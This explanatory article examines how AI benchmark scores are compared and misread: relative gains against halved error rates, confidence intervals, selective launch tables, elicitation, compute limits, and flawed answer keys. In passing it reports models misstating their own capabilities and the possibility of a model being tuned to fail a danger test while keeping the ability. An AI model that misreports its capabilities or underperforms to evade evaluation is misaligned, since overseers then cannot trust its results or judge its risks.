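# Misleading arithmetic in public comparisons of AI model capabilities

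## How two scores are compared

Public claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do rest largely on test scores. A company releases a language model, a program that produces text and computer code on request, and reports that it solves 90% of the problems in a test where its predecessor solved 80%. Journalists, customers and officials then use the two numbers to judge the new model, for instance as slightly better or twice as reliable. The arithmetic is simple, but there are several ways to do it, and even a correct calculation can make a model look better or worse than it is.

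### Benchmarks and their publishers

AI researchers call such a test a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability nobody can measure directly. In their example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. They reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and 81.3% of them used exact match for at least part of the scoring. About 17% had a language model grade some of the answers, which helps when a question has no single right answer.

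A model's score, or accuracy, is the share of a benchmark's questions that it gets right. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to mark each question separately and take the plain average of the marks. If a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a model that gets 160 of 200 questions right scores 80%, and the remaining 20% is its error rate.

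Developers publish scores for their models at launch. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has tables with about forty rows of results comparing the new model with up to five others, including models from Anthropic and Google. Developers do not necessarily rerun their rivals' models for these tables. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic averaged its own coding scores over five trials and copied competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports.

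Independent evaluators such as the companies Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run the models themselves. The US government also does this, through a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other organisations keep leaderboards, public tables that rank models on a benchmark and change as new models come out.

### One improvement, four descriptions

Suppose a developer gives an old and a new model the same 200 questions. The old model gets 160 right and the new one 180, so the score rises from 80% to 90%. There are four common ways to describe this change.

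| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 90 − 80 | up 10 points |
| Relative gain | 10 ÷ 80 | up 12.5% |
| Error rate | 20% to 10% | halved |
| Odds of success | 80:20 to 90:10 | from 4 to 9 |

A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. Of the four forms, it is the only one that readers can convert into a number of questions without knowing the model's starting score, because a 10-point difference on a 200-question test is always 20 questions.

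The relative gain is the change divided by the starting value. By this measure, the new model gets 12.5% more questions right than the old one, which sounds modest. Few readers will realize that the starting score limits the relative gain. A model that starts at 80% can gain at most 25%, even with a perfect score.

The error rate makes the improvement look much larger. The old model made 40 mistakes and the new one makes 20, so someone who has to find and fix them has half as many to fix. A reader told only that the new model makes "half the errors" could easily picture a new generation of technology, but might not bother to switch if told it was "12.5% better".

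Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. The old model succeeds four times for each failure and the new one nine times, so the new model's odds are 2.25 times as high, an increase of 125%. The same 20 questions therefore support both a headline reporting a 12.5% increase and one reporting a 125% increase, and both would pass a fact-check.

In everyday use, "percent" is also ambiguous, because it can mean points or a relative gain. The article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Claude Fable 5 at 64.9 on an index of several benchmarks, "3.5 percent higher" than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier model's score was 61.4 if that means points, or 62.7 if it means a relative gain. The difference is small here, but a "10 percent" improvement on a score of 20% could mean 30% or 22%.

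### How much of a difference could be luck

All four descriptions take 80% and 90% as exact, but another 200 questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied the standard statistical treatment of this problem to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of possible questions. The tester wants to know the average score over that population, and the observed score is an estimate of it.

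The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically stray from one draw of questions to the next. For a score *p* (written as a fraction) on *n* questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With 200 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points for the old model's score of 80% and 2.1 points for the new model's 90%. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the measured score, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The old model's interval is about 74.5% to 85.5%, and the new model's is about 85.8% to 94.2%.

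The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here it is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval for the improvement of about 3 to 17 points. The new model is very probably better, but the size of the improvement is quite uncertain. If the old model's true score is 80%, a gain of 3 points cuts its errors by about 15% and a gain of 17 points cuts them by 85%, so the claim that errors "halved" is near the middle of a very wide range.

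The width of the interval depends on the number of questions. With 50 questions and the same two scores, the interval would run from −4 to 24 points, so the new model might be the worse one. With 1,000 questions, it would run from 7 to 13 points.

Miller's paired analysis can narrow the interval without adding questions. It uses the fact that both models answered the same questions, some of which are hard for nearly every model. In a hypothetical breakdown of the 200 results, both models are right on 156 questions, both are wrong on 16, only the new model is right on 24, and only the old one is right on 4. The new model's 20-question lead comes entirely from the 28 questions on which the two differ. The paired analysis takes the difference on each question first and computes the standard error from those differences. In this example, the standard error falls from 3.5 to about 2.5 points,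 and the interval narrows to between 5 and 15 points. An unpaired comparison would need nearly twice as many questions to reach the same precision.

The breakdown is invented but plausible. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic found for leading models on popular benchmarks. But a paired analysis requires each model's result on every question, and a table of averages does not include those results.

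Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how such an analysis can overturn a first impression. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test of 164 questions and by 2.7 on a multilingual test of 2,500. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, although Dreadnought seems better because it wins two of the three tests, and by larger margins. The coding test is too short to settle a gap of 3 points, and the multilingual test has just 250 distinct problems, each in several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too, so the 2,500 answers provide less information than 2,500 independent ones would. In real data from a reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the standard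 error.

A second kind of luck comes from the models, which may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, criticizes testers for often treating models as if they always gave the same output. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Under Miller's assumptions, a tester who asks 198 questions once each can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points; with ten answers per question, the threshold drops to 7.5. Repetition cannot remove the luck in the choice of questions. To address that, Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

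Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the simple formula understates the uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case of a 100% score, the formula gives a standard error of zero, whether the test had ten questions or ten thousand.

### Current practice

Official advice now largely follows Miller. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to report results with standard errors or intervals. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions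 were chosen, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Saying that a new model "did better on this test" therefore requires less evidence than saying that it is better at mathematics.

Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra give scores to a tenth of a point, without confidence intervals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, they list Astra at 96.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 94.6%, a difference of fewer than three questions. If each model answered each question once, the unpaired 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −3 to 6 points, so the test does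 not show which model is better at such questions.

Even when developers draw error bars, readers can misjudge them. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that the bars mostly span one standard error on each side and are often unlabeled. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. In the 200-question example, one-standard-error bars would leave a clear gap between the models, from 82.8% to 87.9%, while the 95% bars almost touch.

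The company Mercor prints a margin beside each score on its software-engineering leaderboard. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists Fable 5 at 65.5% ± 6.2% and Opus 4.8 at 45.3% ± 6.3%. The lead could be anywhere from 11 to 29 points if the margins are 95% intervals, or from 3 to 38 if they are single standard errors. Fable 5 leads in both cases. The next four models are within five points of one another, and their order could easily change on a fresh set of tasks.

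*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that readers who have only the two scores' intervals declare no winner when those intervals overlap. This rule is safe but a little too strict, and applying it mechanically would hide some real progress. If the new model had scored 89% instead of 90%, the two 95% intervals would have overlapped slightly, but the interval for the difference would still have excluded zero, at about 2 to 16 points.

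### What "misleading" means

A score without an uncertainty interval is incomplete but not necessarily misleading. Here, a misleading figure is one that is correct but predictably leads readers to a false belief.

The definition is close to one from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which handles complaints about the public use of statistics. In *A new definition* (September 2024), OSR says it is concerned when an otherwise accurate statement conveys something that the wider statistical evidence would not support. Its example is interest rates that fell from March to April but remained higher than at the start of the year. Saying that they fell between those months is correct, saying that they "are falling" may be misleading, and saying that they are at an all-time low is wrong.

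OSR leaves the speaker's intention out of its definition because intentions are hard to establish and arguing about them causes needless controversy. The same is true of AI companies' intentions, so the definition here doesn't require an intent to deceive. OSR also dropped earlier wording about what audiences come to believe, partly because the same fact can lead people to opposite conclusions about what should happen. This is rarely a problem with beliefs about how well a model performs, so the definition here can include what readers conclude. "Half the errors" is misleading if readers predictably conclude that the model now solves twice as many problems, and "12.5% better" is misleading if they predictably conclude that the burden of checking its work has barely changed.

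Fabrication and contamination are separate problems from misleading arithmetic. A fabricated score is simply incorrect, while contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data. A contaminated score may be an accurate count of right answers, but it partly reflects memory, and choosing a better comparison will not fix that. The solution is to test the model on questions it has not seen. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme with datasets that developers cannot access, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported.

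Apart from those two cases, whether a correct number misleads depends mostly on four choices behind it. One is the denominator, the number a change is divided by. OpenAI describes Astra as "three times less likely" than its predecessor to misstate its own capabilities, which fits a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% on an internal test. The same change is a relative gain of 9% when divided by the share of acceptable answers instead.

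A comparison also depends on the reference group, the people or models a score is compared with. A percentile, for example, is the share of a group that scored below a given result, so it can change when the group changes, even if the model's answers stay the same.

The number of attempts allowed also affects a score. On a benchmark for reverse-engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Researchers call the share of tasks solved within k attempts pass@k.

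Finally, there are the test conditions, which include the instructions, tools, computing effort and treatment of refusals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports a score of 93% on GPQA Diamond, with the older Opus 4.8 answering any question that Claude Fable 5 declined. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the score at 56% when refusals are counted as failures.

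## Three views of what headline numbers are worth

Claude Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond, 93% and 56%, are both correct, but researchers who work on AI evaluation disagree about how readers should treat such scores. Some tell readers to discount published scores, because publishers prefer the flattering version. Others worry more about scores that make a model look weaker than it is. A third group thinks most scores can rank models but cannot measure the gaps between them, which would make much of the arithmetic meaningless.

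### Publishers choose the flattering number

In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan, a safety researcher who works on evaluations, argues for discounting headline numbers because developers have so much freedom in how they test. They can pick from dozens of benchmarks, and for each one they also pick the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, and whether the model reasons step by step before it answers. Customers and journalists use the results to decide which company is ahead, so a developer gains from every choice that favors its own model. Fact-checking does not catch this because, in Chan's experience, the specific claims are "almost always correct".

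If the incentive argument is right, published leads should shrink when someone repeats the comparison on equal terms. Sampling error alone gives no reason to expect this, because luck in the choice of questions favors one model as often as another and averages out over many comparisons. Selection shifts the published numbers in favor of the publisher's model every time. Suppose two models are equally good and chance alone decides which is ahead on each of ten benchmarks. A developer then has a 38% chance of leading on at least six, and can publish a table of six wins and no losses.

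Chan gives the example of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o, which reported 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but the models it was compared with had not. With the same method as the others, it scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The post also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used when it launched Claude 3. Chan suspects that GPT-4o did worse on the missing four, but has no results to show it.

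A comparison can favor the developer's own model even when the developer acts in good faith. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 using OpenAI's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Those versions beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks Chan could compare. But OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, and Chan considers Anthropic's choice reasonable. Chan, who has used both models, thinks Opus was slightly better. A developer has the newest version of its own model and knows how to get good results from it, but may have only old scores for its rivals' models.

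Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. It therefore adds results from its own test runs and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether they are good or bad.

In one of Chan's cases, a company's analysis made its own model look less capable. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped experts and students with five stages of making a biological weapon. By Chan's account, the experts did better at all five stages with the model, and the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, which called for a threshold five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. This still fits the incentive argument if "flattering" means whatever the publisher would like readers to believe, since a company would like its model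 to look good at coding and harmless at biology. But it is a single case, and Chan offers no evidence that OpenAI chose the method for that reason.

### The striking number can be the useful one

Concern about understatement is older than the current models. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) agreed that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the media, but found that academic researchers often understated what models could do. In a random sample of ten 2021 conference papers that analyzed language models, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%. Someone who relied on papers about BERT would have badly underestimated what newer models could do.

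Bowman sees two harms in this. Companies that watch a system work well will stop listening to researchers who called it incapable, even when those researchers are right that it is biased or dangerous. And nobody can prepare for the effects of better systems without understanding current ones clearly.

Even an up-to-date score can hide progress, especially near the top of its scale. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task of many steps in which any mistake is fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. The length of task that it completes with probability *s* is therefore

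ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that is right 98% of the time per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. The task length doubles and then grows tenfold, but a chart of per-step scores shows gains of only 1 point and 0.9 points, so the curve appears to flatten out.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration, and their experiments depart from it. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew, partly because earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering. The experiments still supported the main point.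 Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, so a test of single steps would have rated them about equal, but the larger ones stayed accurate for far more turns than the smaller ones. The practical importance of this difference depends on the work, because a user who can easily check each step does not need the model to get 700 in a row right.

Evaluators have a further reason to look for the high number when they test for dangerous abilities. Someone might steal a model and retrain it, and if a company releases it widely, many users will try many approaches. METR (2024), a group that tests models for risky capabilities, therefore recommends measuring what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work. In its guidelines on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, METR advises testers to use the highest-performing version they have. If a run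 fails for a trivial reason, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, METR says they should fix the problem and try again, or count the run as a success. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

METR also mentions the worry that a developer who wants a low score, rather than the usual high one, could adjust a model to fail a particular danger test while keeping most of the underlying ability. A tester who makes no effort at elicitation would then report the low score.

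Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how much test results can understate a model's abilities when testers limit its tokens, the chunks of text that it reads and writes while it works. *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. (AISI does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain.) Models solved around 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

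A low limit on computing cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models make better use of a high limit. A capped test can therefore understate the newest models most, which also understates the pace of progress. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats that score as a lower bound. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

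AISI's findings do not contradict Chan's, because Chan's examples concern the gap between rival models and AISI's concern the level a single model can reach. A launch table can exaggerate the new model's lead while understating what every model in it can do.

### Most scores have no natural unit

Both of these positions assume that an improvement has a true size, which a headline can exaggerate or understate. An argument that appeared in February 2026 challenges this assumption. Most benchmarks are mixtures of tasks, and their scores distort differences in ability depending on which tasks the designers happened to include. A small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the score if the benchmark has many tasks of similar difficulty, while a large gain may hardly show across a range of difficulty with few tasks.

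The 200-question example shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The old model got 160 right and the new one 180. If the designers had left out 100 easy questions that both models answered correctly, the scores would have been 60% and 80%, a gain of 20 points instead of 10. The relative gain would have been 33% instead of 12.5%, though the error rate would still have halved. If they had instead added 200 questions that neither model could answer, the scores would have been 40% and 45%. The relative gain would have stayed at 12.5%, but the error rate would have fallen by only a twelfth. Each measure of improvement can therefore change without any change in the models, because it depends partly on questions that do not distinguish between them.

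The main example in February was FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is clearly not halfway to automating mathematics. It is also not obvious how a model that scores 50% differs from one that scores 30%, beyond having solved 60 more problems. A new training method might have made it much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems might be similar and the model might have learned one skill they all require. The score would be the same in either case, so the only way to tell is to examine the problems.

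Even the ranking of models can be doubtful. FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers of difficulty, but a model that solves more of the easier problems does not always solve more of the hardest ones. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models seemed to show this. One had solved about 40% of the problems in the three lower tiers and 20% in the hardest, while the other had solved about 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

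On this view, benchmark scores can support a loose ranking and show when models first manage a certain kind of task, but not that progress is slowing down, that models are "more than halfway" to human skill, or that a trend will reach some level by the end of the year. Pooling many benchmarks may not help much, because their designers tend to make similar choices, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to three independent observations.

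The argument had exceptions. Some measures estimate a quantity that exists outside the test, such as the profit an AI agent makes, how much faster people work with AI help, or the length of task a model can complete. Others use the activity's own units, such as Elo ratings in chess. A benchmark might also deserve some trust if its designers sampled tasks in a principled way, for instance to represent the work done in certain jobs.

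Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends the doubt to most of these exceptions. Lewis asks for an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. To qualify, a measure of AI must track a trait in equal steps, and that trait must be practically identical to what people care about. A 100-metre time meets both conditions as a measure of running speed, but only the first as a measure of football ability.

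Lewis thinks time horizons fail in the same way. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 293 minutes, and that Opus 4.6 had the same chance on tasks that take 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability, that one upgrade would be a larger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so each doubling may reflect an ordinary step in ability. Elo ratings do measure the odds of winning, but those odds can overstate a difference in ability. The best chess programs never lose to people, yet few would call them infinitely better at chess.

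Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Lewis also concedes that people can often rank large gaps by size without a unit. For example, most would agree that the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States.

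The argument is convincing about claims like "twice as capable", but less so when a number answers a practical question directly. If a company tries two models on a fair sample of its own invoices and finds 40 mistakes from one and 20 from the other, it doesn't need a theory of ability to know how many corrections its staff will have to make.

### Attempts to build a common scale

One reader who replied to Lewis's essay pointed out that temperature was hard to measure too, because scales based on different physical effects can agree only at the points where people force them to. The reader added that engineers manage by picking an outcome they need and checking whether the available measurements predict it. Another reader wrote that basically everyone who works on these AI metrics already agrees with Lewis.

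Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had already tried to put different benchmarks on one scale. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predict the score as

σ( *α*(*C* − *D*) ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In effect, it takes the odds of success as its unit. A rise from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and so does a rise from 50% to 69% on the same benchmark, so the two count as equal gains in capability.

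Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and that GPT-5's value of about 2.6 means little by itself. They suggest two ways to interpret the units. One is to compare a gap with a familiar one. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 is. The other is to convert capability into time horizons, which correlate well with it. Epoch AI uses the same method for its index, where a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale.

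Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the chosen curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well. On the straight line, going from 80% to 90% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 60%, while on the chosen curve it is the same as going from 50% to 69%. The data do not show which is right, though Lewis does not expect the choice to change the overall picture much. A more serious worry is that people design new benchmarks around the abilities of current models, so the scale may shift along with the models it measures. Ho and colleagues also estimate that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, although many users found the later upgrade less impressive.

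In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) begin instead with the tasks. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or understanding of other minds. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5+", with examples. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers then tested 15 models on the questions and estimated how high a level each model could handle on every rubric. These levels form a profile of the model that does not depend on which other models took the test. If a model has reached only level 2 in a skill, it will probably fail a question that demands level 4, and the gap in that skill explains the failure.

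An average score does not help anyone predict whether a model will solve a particular problem, even a very easy one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their method predicted success on individual questions better than the alternatives they tried, especially on kinds of task that were new to the predictor. These results do not prove that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Whether the steps are equal matters for drawing a trend line, but not for deciding whether to give a model a certain job.

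Q16, a company that plans to assess AI every quarter, replied to Lewis that it will try to avoid the problem by asking a panel how likely AI is to be close to a defined threshold. Probabilities already have a scale, but Q16 admits that defining the threshold raises the same difficulty.

### Where the disagreements lie

Some of these disputes depend on who will use the number. One is whether the share of right answers or the share of wrong ones is more informative when a model's score is already high. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning supports using the share of wrong answers if a single mistake can ruin a long task, but it gives less guidance where people check every answer anyway. The value of comparisons with people also depends on the user, since a model can outscore most of the public and still be of little use to a specialist.

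The sharpest conflict is over attempts and test conditions. METR tells evaluators to use the best version of a model and to repair its trivial failures. Chan's complaint would apply to a launch table that treated one model this way and not its rivals. A customer choosing between two models needs them tested under equal conditions, while an official judging a danger needs to know what a determined user could achieve. AISI has faced both demands in its own work. When it tracks the trend in cyber abilities, it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do.

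Researchers could help establish whether errors lean one way by repeating the comparisons in company announcements on equal terms. They could also check whether tests for dangerous capabilities understate what models can do as often as launch charts overstate it.

The dispute over units matters most for forecasts. The slope of a line through past scores is meaningful only if the steps on the scale are equal, and Epoch AI and Lewis disagree about whether any current scale has equal steps. One way to make progress is to check whether a scale predicts something that has its own unit, such as hours of work saved.

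## Percentage points, relative gains and halved error rates

A developer can report an improvement as a relative increase in right answers or a relative decrease in wrong ones. The two percentages are similar when scores are near 50% but very different when scores are near 0% or 100%. The table compares three improvements, each on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks.

| Score | Extra tasks solved | Relative gain in score | Change in error rate |
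|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 20 | 100% | down 2% |
| 50% to 75% | 250 | 50% | down 50% |
| 98% to 99% | 10 | 1% | down 50% |

When a model's score on a 1,000-task test rises from 2% to 4%, the developer can truthfully announce that the score has doubled. But the new model still fails 960 tasks, compared with 980 for the old one, so anyone hoping to hand over the work would barely notice. When the score rises from 98% to 99%, the developer can say that errors have halved, although the new model solves only ten more tasks. The step from 50% to 75% is by far the largest in tasks solved, with 250 more, yet "errors halved" makes it sound no bigger than the step from 98% to 99%.

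"Half the errors" is rarely the same as "twice as capable". If capability means the number of tasks solved, halving the errors doubles it only when the score rises from one third to two thirds. From a higher starting point, halving the errors less than doubles the score, and a score above 50% cannot double at all. From a lower starting point, it more than doubles the score. A model that goes from 10% to 55% halves its errors but solves five and a half times as many tasks.

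The value of the change depends on what people do with the output. Suppose a model processes 1,000 invoices for a company, and a clerk spends two minutes checking each one and twenty minutes correcting each mistake. At a score of 98% the clerk needs 40 hours, and at 99% a little under 37. Halving the errors saves only 8% of the clerk's time, because most of that time is spent checking correct invoices. If the company pays the invoices without checking them, it makes half as many wrong payments, and the error ratio is the right figure to quote.

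### Long chains of steps

The strongest argument for comparing error rates as ratios comes from long tasks in which a single mistake means failure. By the formula that Sinha and colleagues use, halving a model's error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake, from about 69 to 138.

The doubling follows from the logarithm in the formula. For a small error rate *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*, so the length of chain that a model completes half the time is roughly

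0.69 / *e*.

Halving *e* therefore doubles the length, whether the error rate falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%.

Doubling the length of chain a model can complete does not double its chance of success on a given task. When accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.5%, success on a 10-step task rises from 90% to 95%. On a 69-step task it rises from 50% to 71%, and on a 500-step task it rises twelvefold, from 0.7% to about 8%. Readers therefore need to know the length of a task to work out how much halving the error rate per step improves the chance of success.

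These calculations assume that every step has the same, independent chance of failing, which the running-total experiments contradict for some models. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, Qwen3-32B, the best performer in one of the tests, would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error, but its actual chance fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The researchers planted a chosen share of wrong answers in the conversation and measured accuracy at turn 100, which showed that earlier mistakes were partly to blame. Smaller models also did worse at turn 100 than at the start when the history contained no errors, while models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stayed nearly perfect in that case.

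The two effects matter for different kinds of work. If the first mistake ruins the task, it doesn't matter whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, and only the decline in accuracy that occurs even with a flawless history can shorten the chain. In that case, the formula may be fairly accurate for the largest models but too optimistic for small ones. If someone can repair mistakes afterwards, early errors do matter, because avoiding one may prevent several later.

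Errors can also cluster in a few answers, which makes the formula too pessimistic. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of how three AI tools answered questions about documents, found hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in 12 of 40 responses. Gemini's ten responses contained about 16 hallucinations, all in four responses. If the 16 had fallen at random, about eight of the ten responses would have contained at least one. Forty responses are too few to establish how strongly errors cluster in general, but they show why an average error rate is not enough to work out how often a whole piece of work will be right. To learn that, testers have to run models on long tasks, as they do when they estimate time horizons.

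### Wrong answers in the answer key

Error ratios are more vulnerable to faults in the test than differences in percentage points are, because they depend on small error rates, and faults can account for much of a small error rate.

When models score near the top of a benchmark, errors in the answer key make progress look slower than it is. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong answer in the key. The old model gets 20 of the other 980 questions wrong, the new one gets 10 wrong, and both answer the 20 faulty questions correctly. The true error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the grader marks the correct answers to the faulty questions wrong, so the published rates are 4% and 3%. The difference is still one percentage point, but the error rate appears to fall by a quarter instead of a half. With 50 faulty questions, the published rates would be 7% and 6%,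 a cut of only 14%.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for such questions in nine widely used benchmarks. They assumed that a model that does well on the rest of a test should be more likely to get any given question right. Questions whose results don't fit this pattern may be flawed, so an expert reviews them. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and confirmed flaws in up to 42 of the 50 (84%). Because these questions had already been flagged as suspicious, the 84% is a poor guide to how many questions in a whole benchmark are flawed. For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Truong and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5% of all questions.

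Some of the faults were in the automatic grading. On one GSM8K question with prices in dollars and cents, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. The researchers reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30 invalid, and more than nine in ten of those had grading problems. This share is much higher than the earlier estimate of 5%, mainly because that estimate counted only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

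The invented example assumed that the faults lowered both models' scores by the same number of marks, but real faults may not. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the questions were revised and second from the top afterwards. Subtracting a fixed allowance for bad questions would not have corrected the ranking.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news article from the university institute that partly funded the research, also used the wrong denominator. It reported that 5% of thousands of benchmarks could have serious flaws. Truong and colleagues' 5% refers to the questions in one benchmark, and they examined nine benchmarks, not thousands.

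### "Fewer hallucinations"

OpenAI has used error ratios to announce several models. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, according to the statement TechInformed quoted. With its slower "thinking" mode on, GPT-5 was about 80% less likely to make a factual error than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. Fortune (2025) repeated both percentages.

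OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which accompanies its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows the absolute rates. A system card is a report on a model's testing that the developer publishes at launch.

| Models compared | What OpenAI counted | Old | New | Points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Incorrect claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | −3.3 | −26% |
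| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | −9.0 | −44% |
| o3 and GPT-5 thinking | Incorrect claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | −8.2 | −65% |
| o3 and GPT-5 thinking | Responses with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | −17.2 | −78% |

The headline figures of 45% and 80% are the response-level changes, slightly rounded up. They are fairly sound, since 17 fewer faulty responses in every 100 is a large improvement in absolute terms too. But the launch statement referred to "a factual error", while the chart includes only responses with a major one. The claim-level rates also include minor errors, so they differ from the response-level rates in what counts as an error as well as in their denominators.

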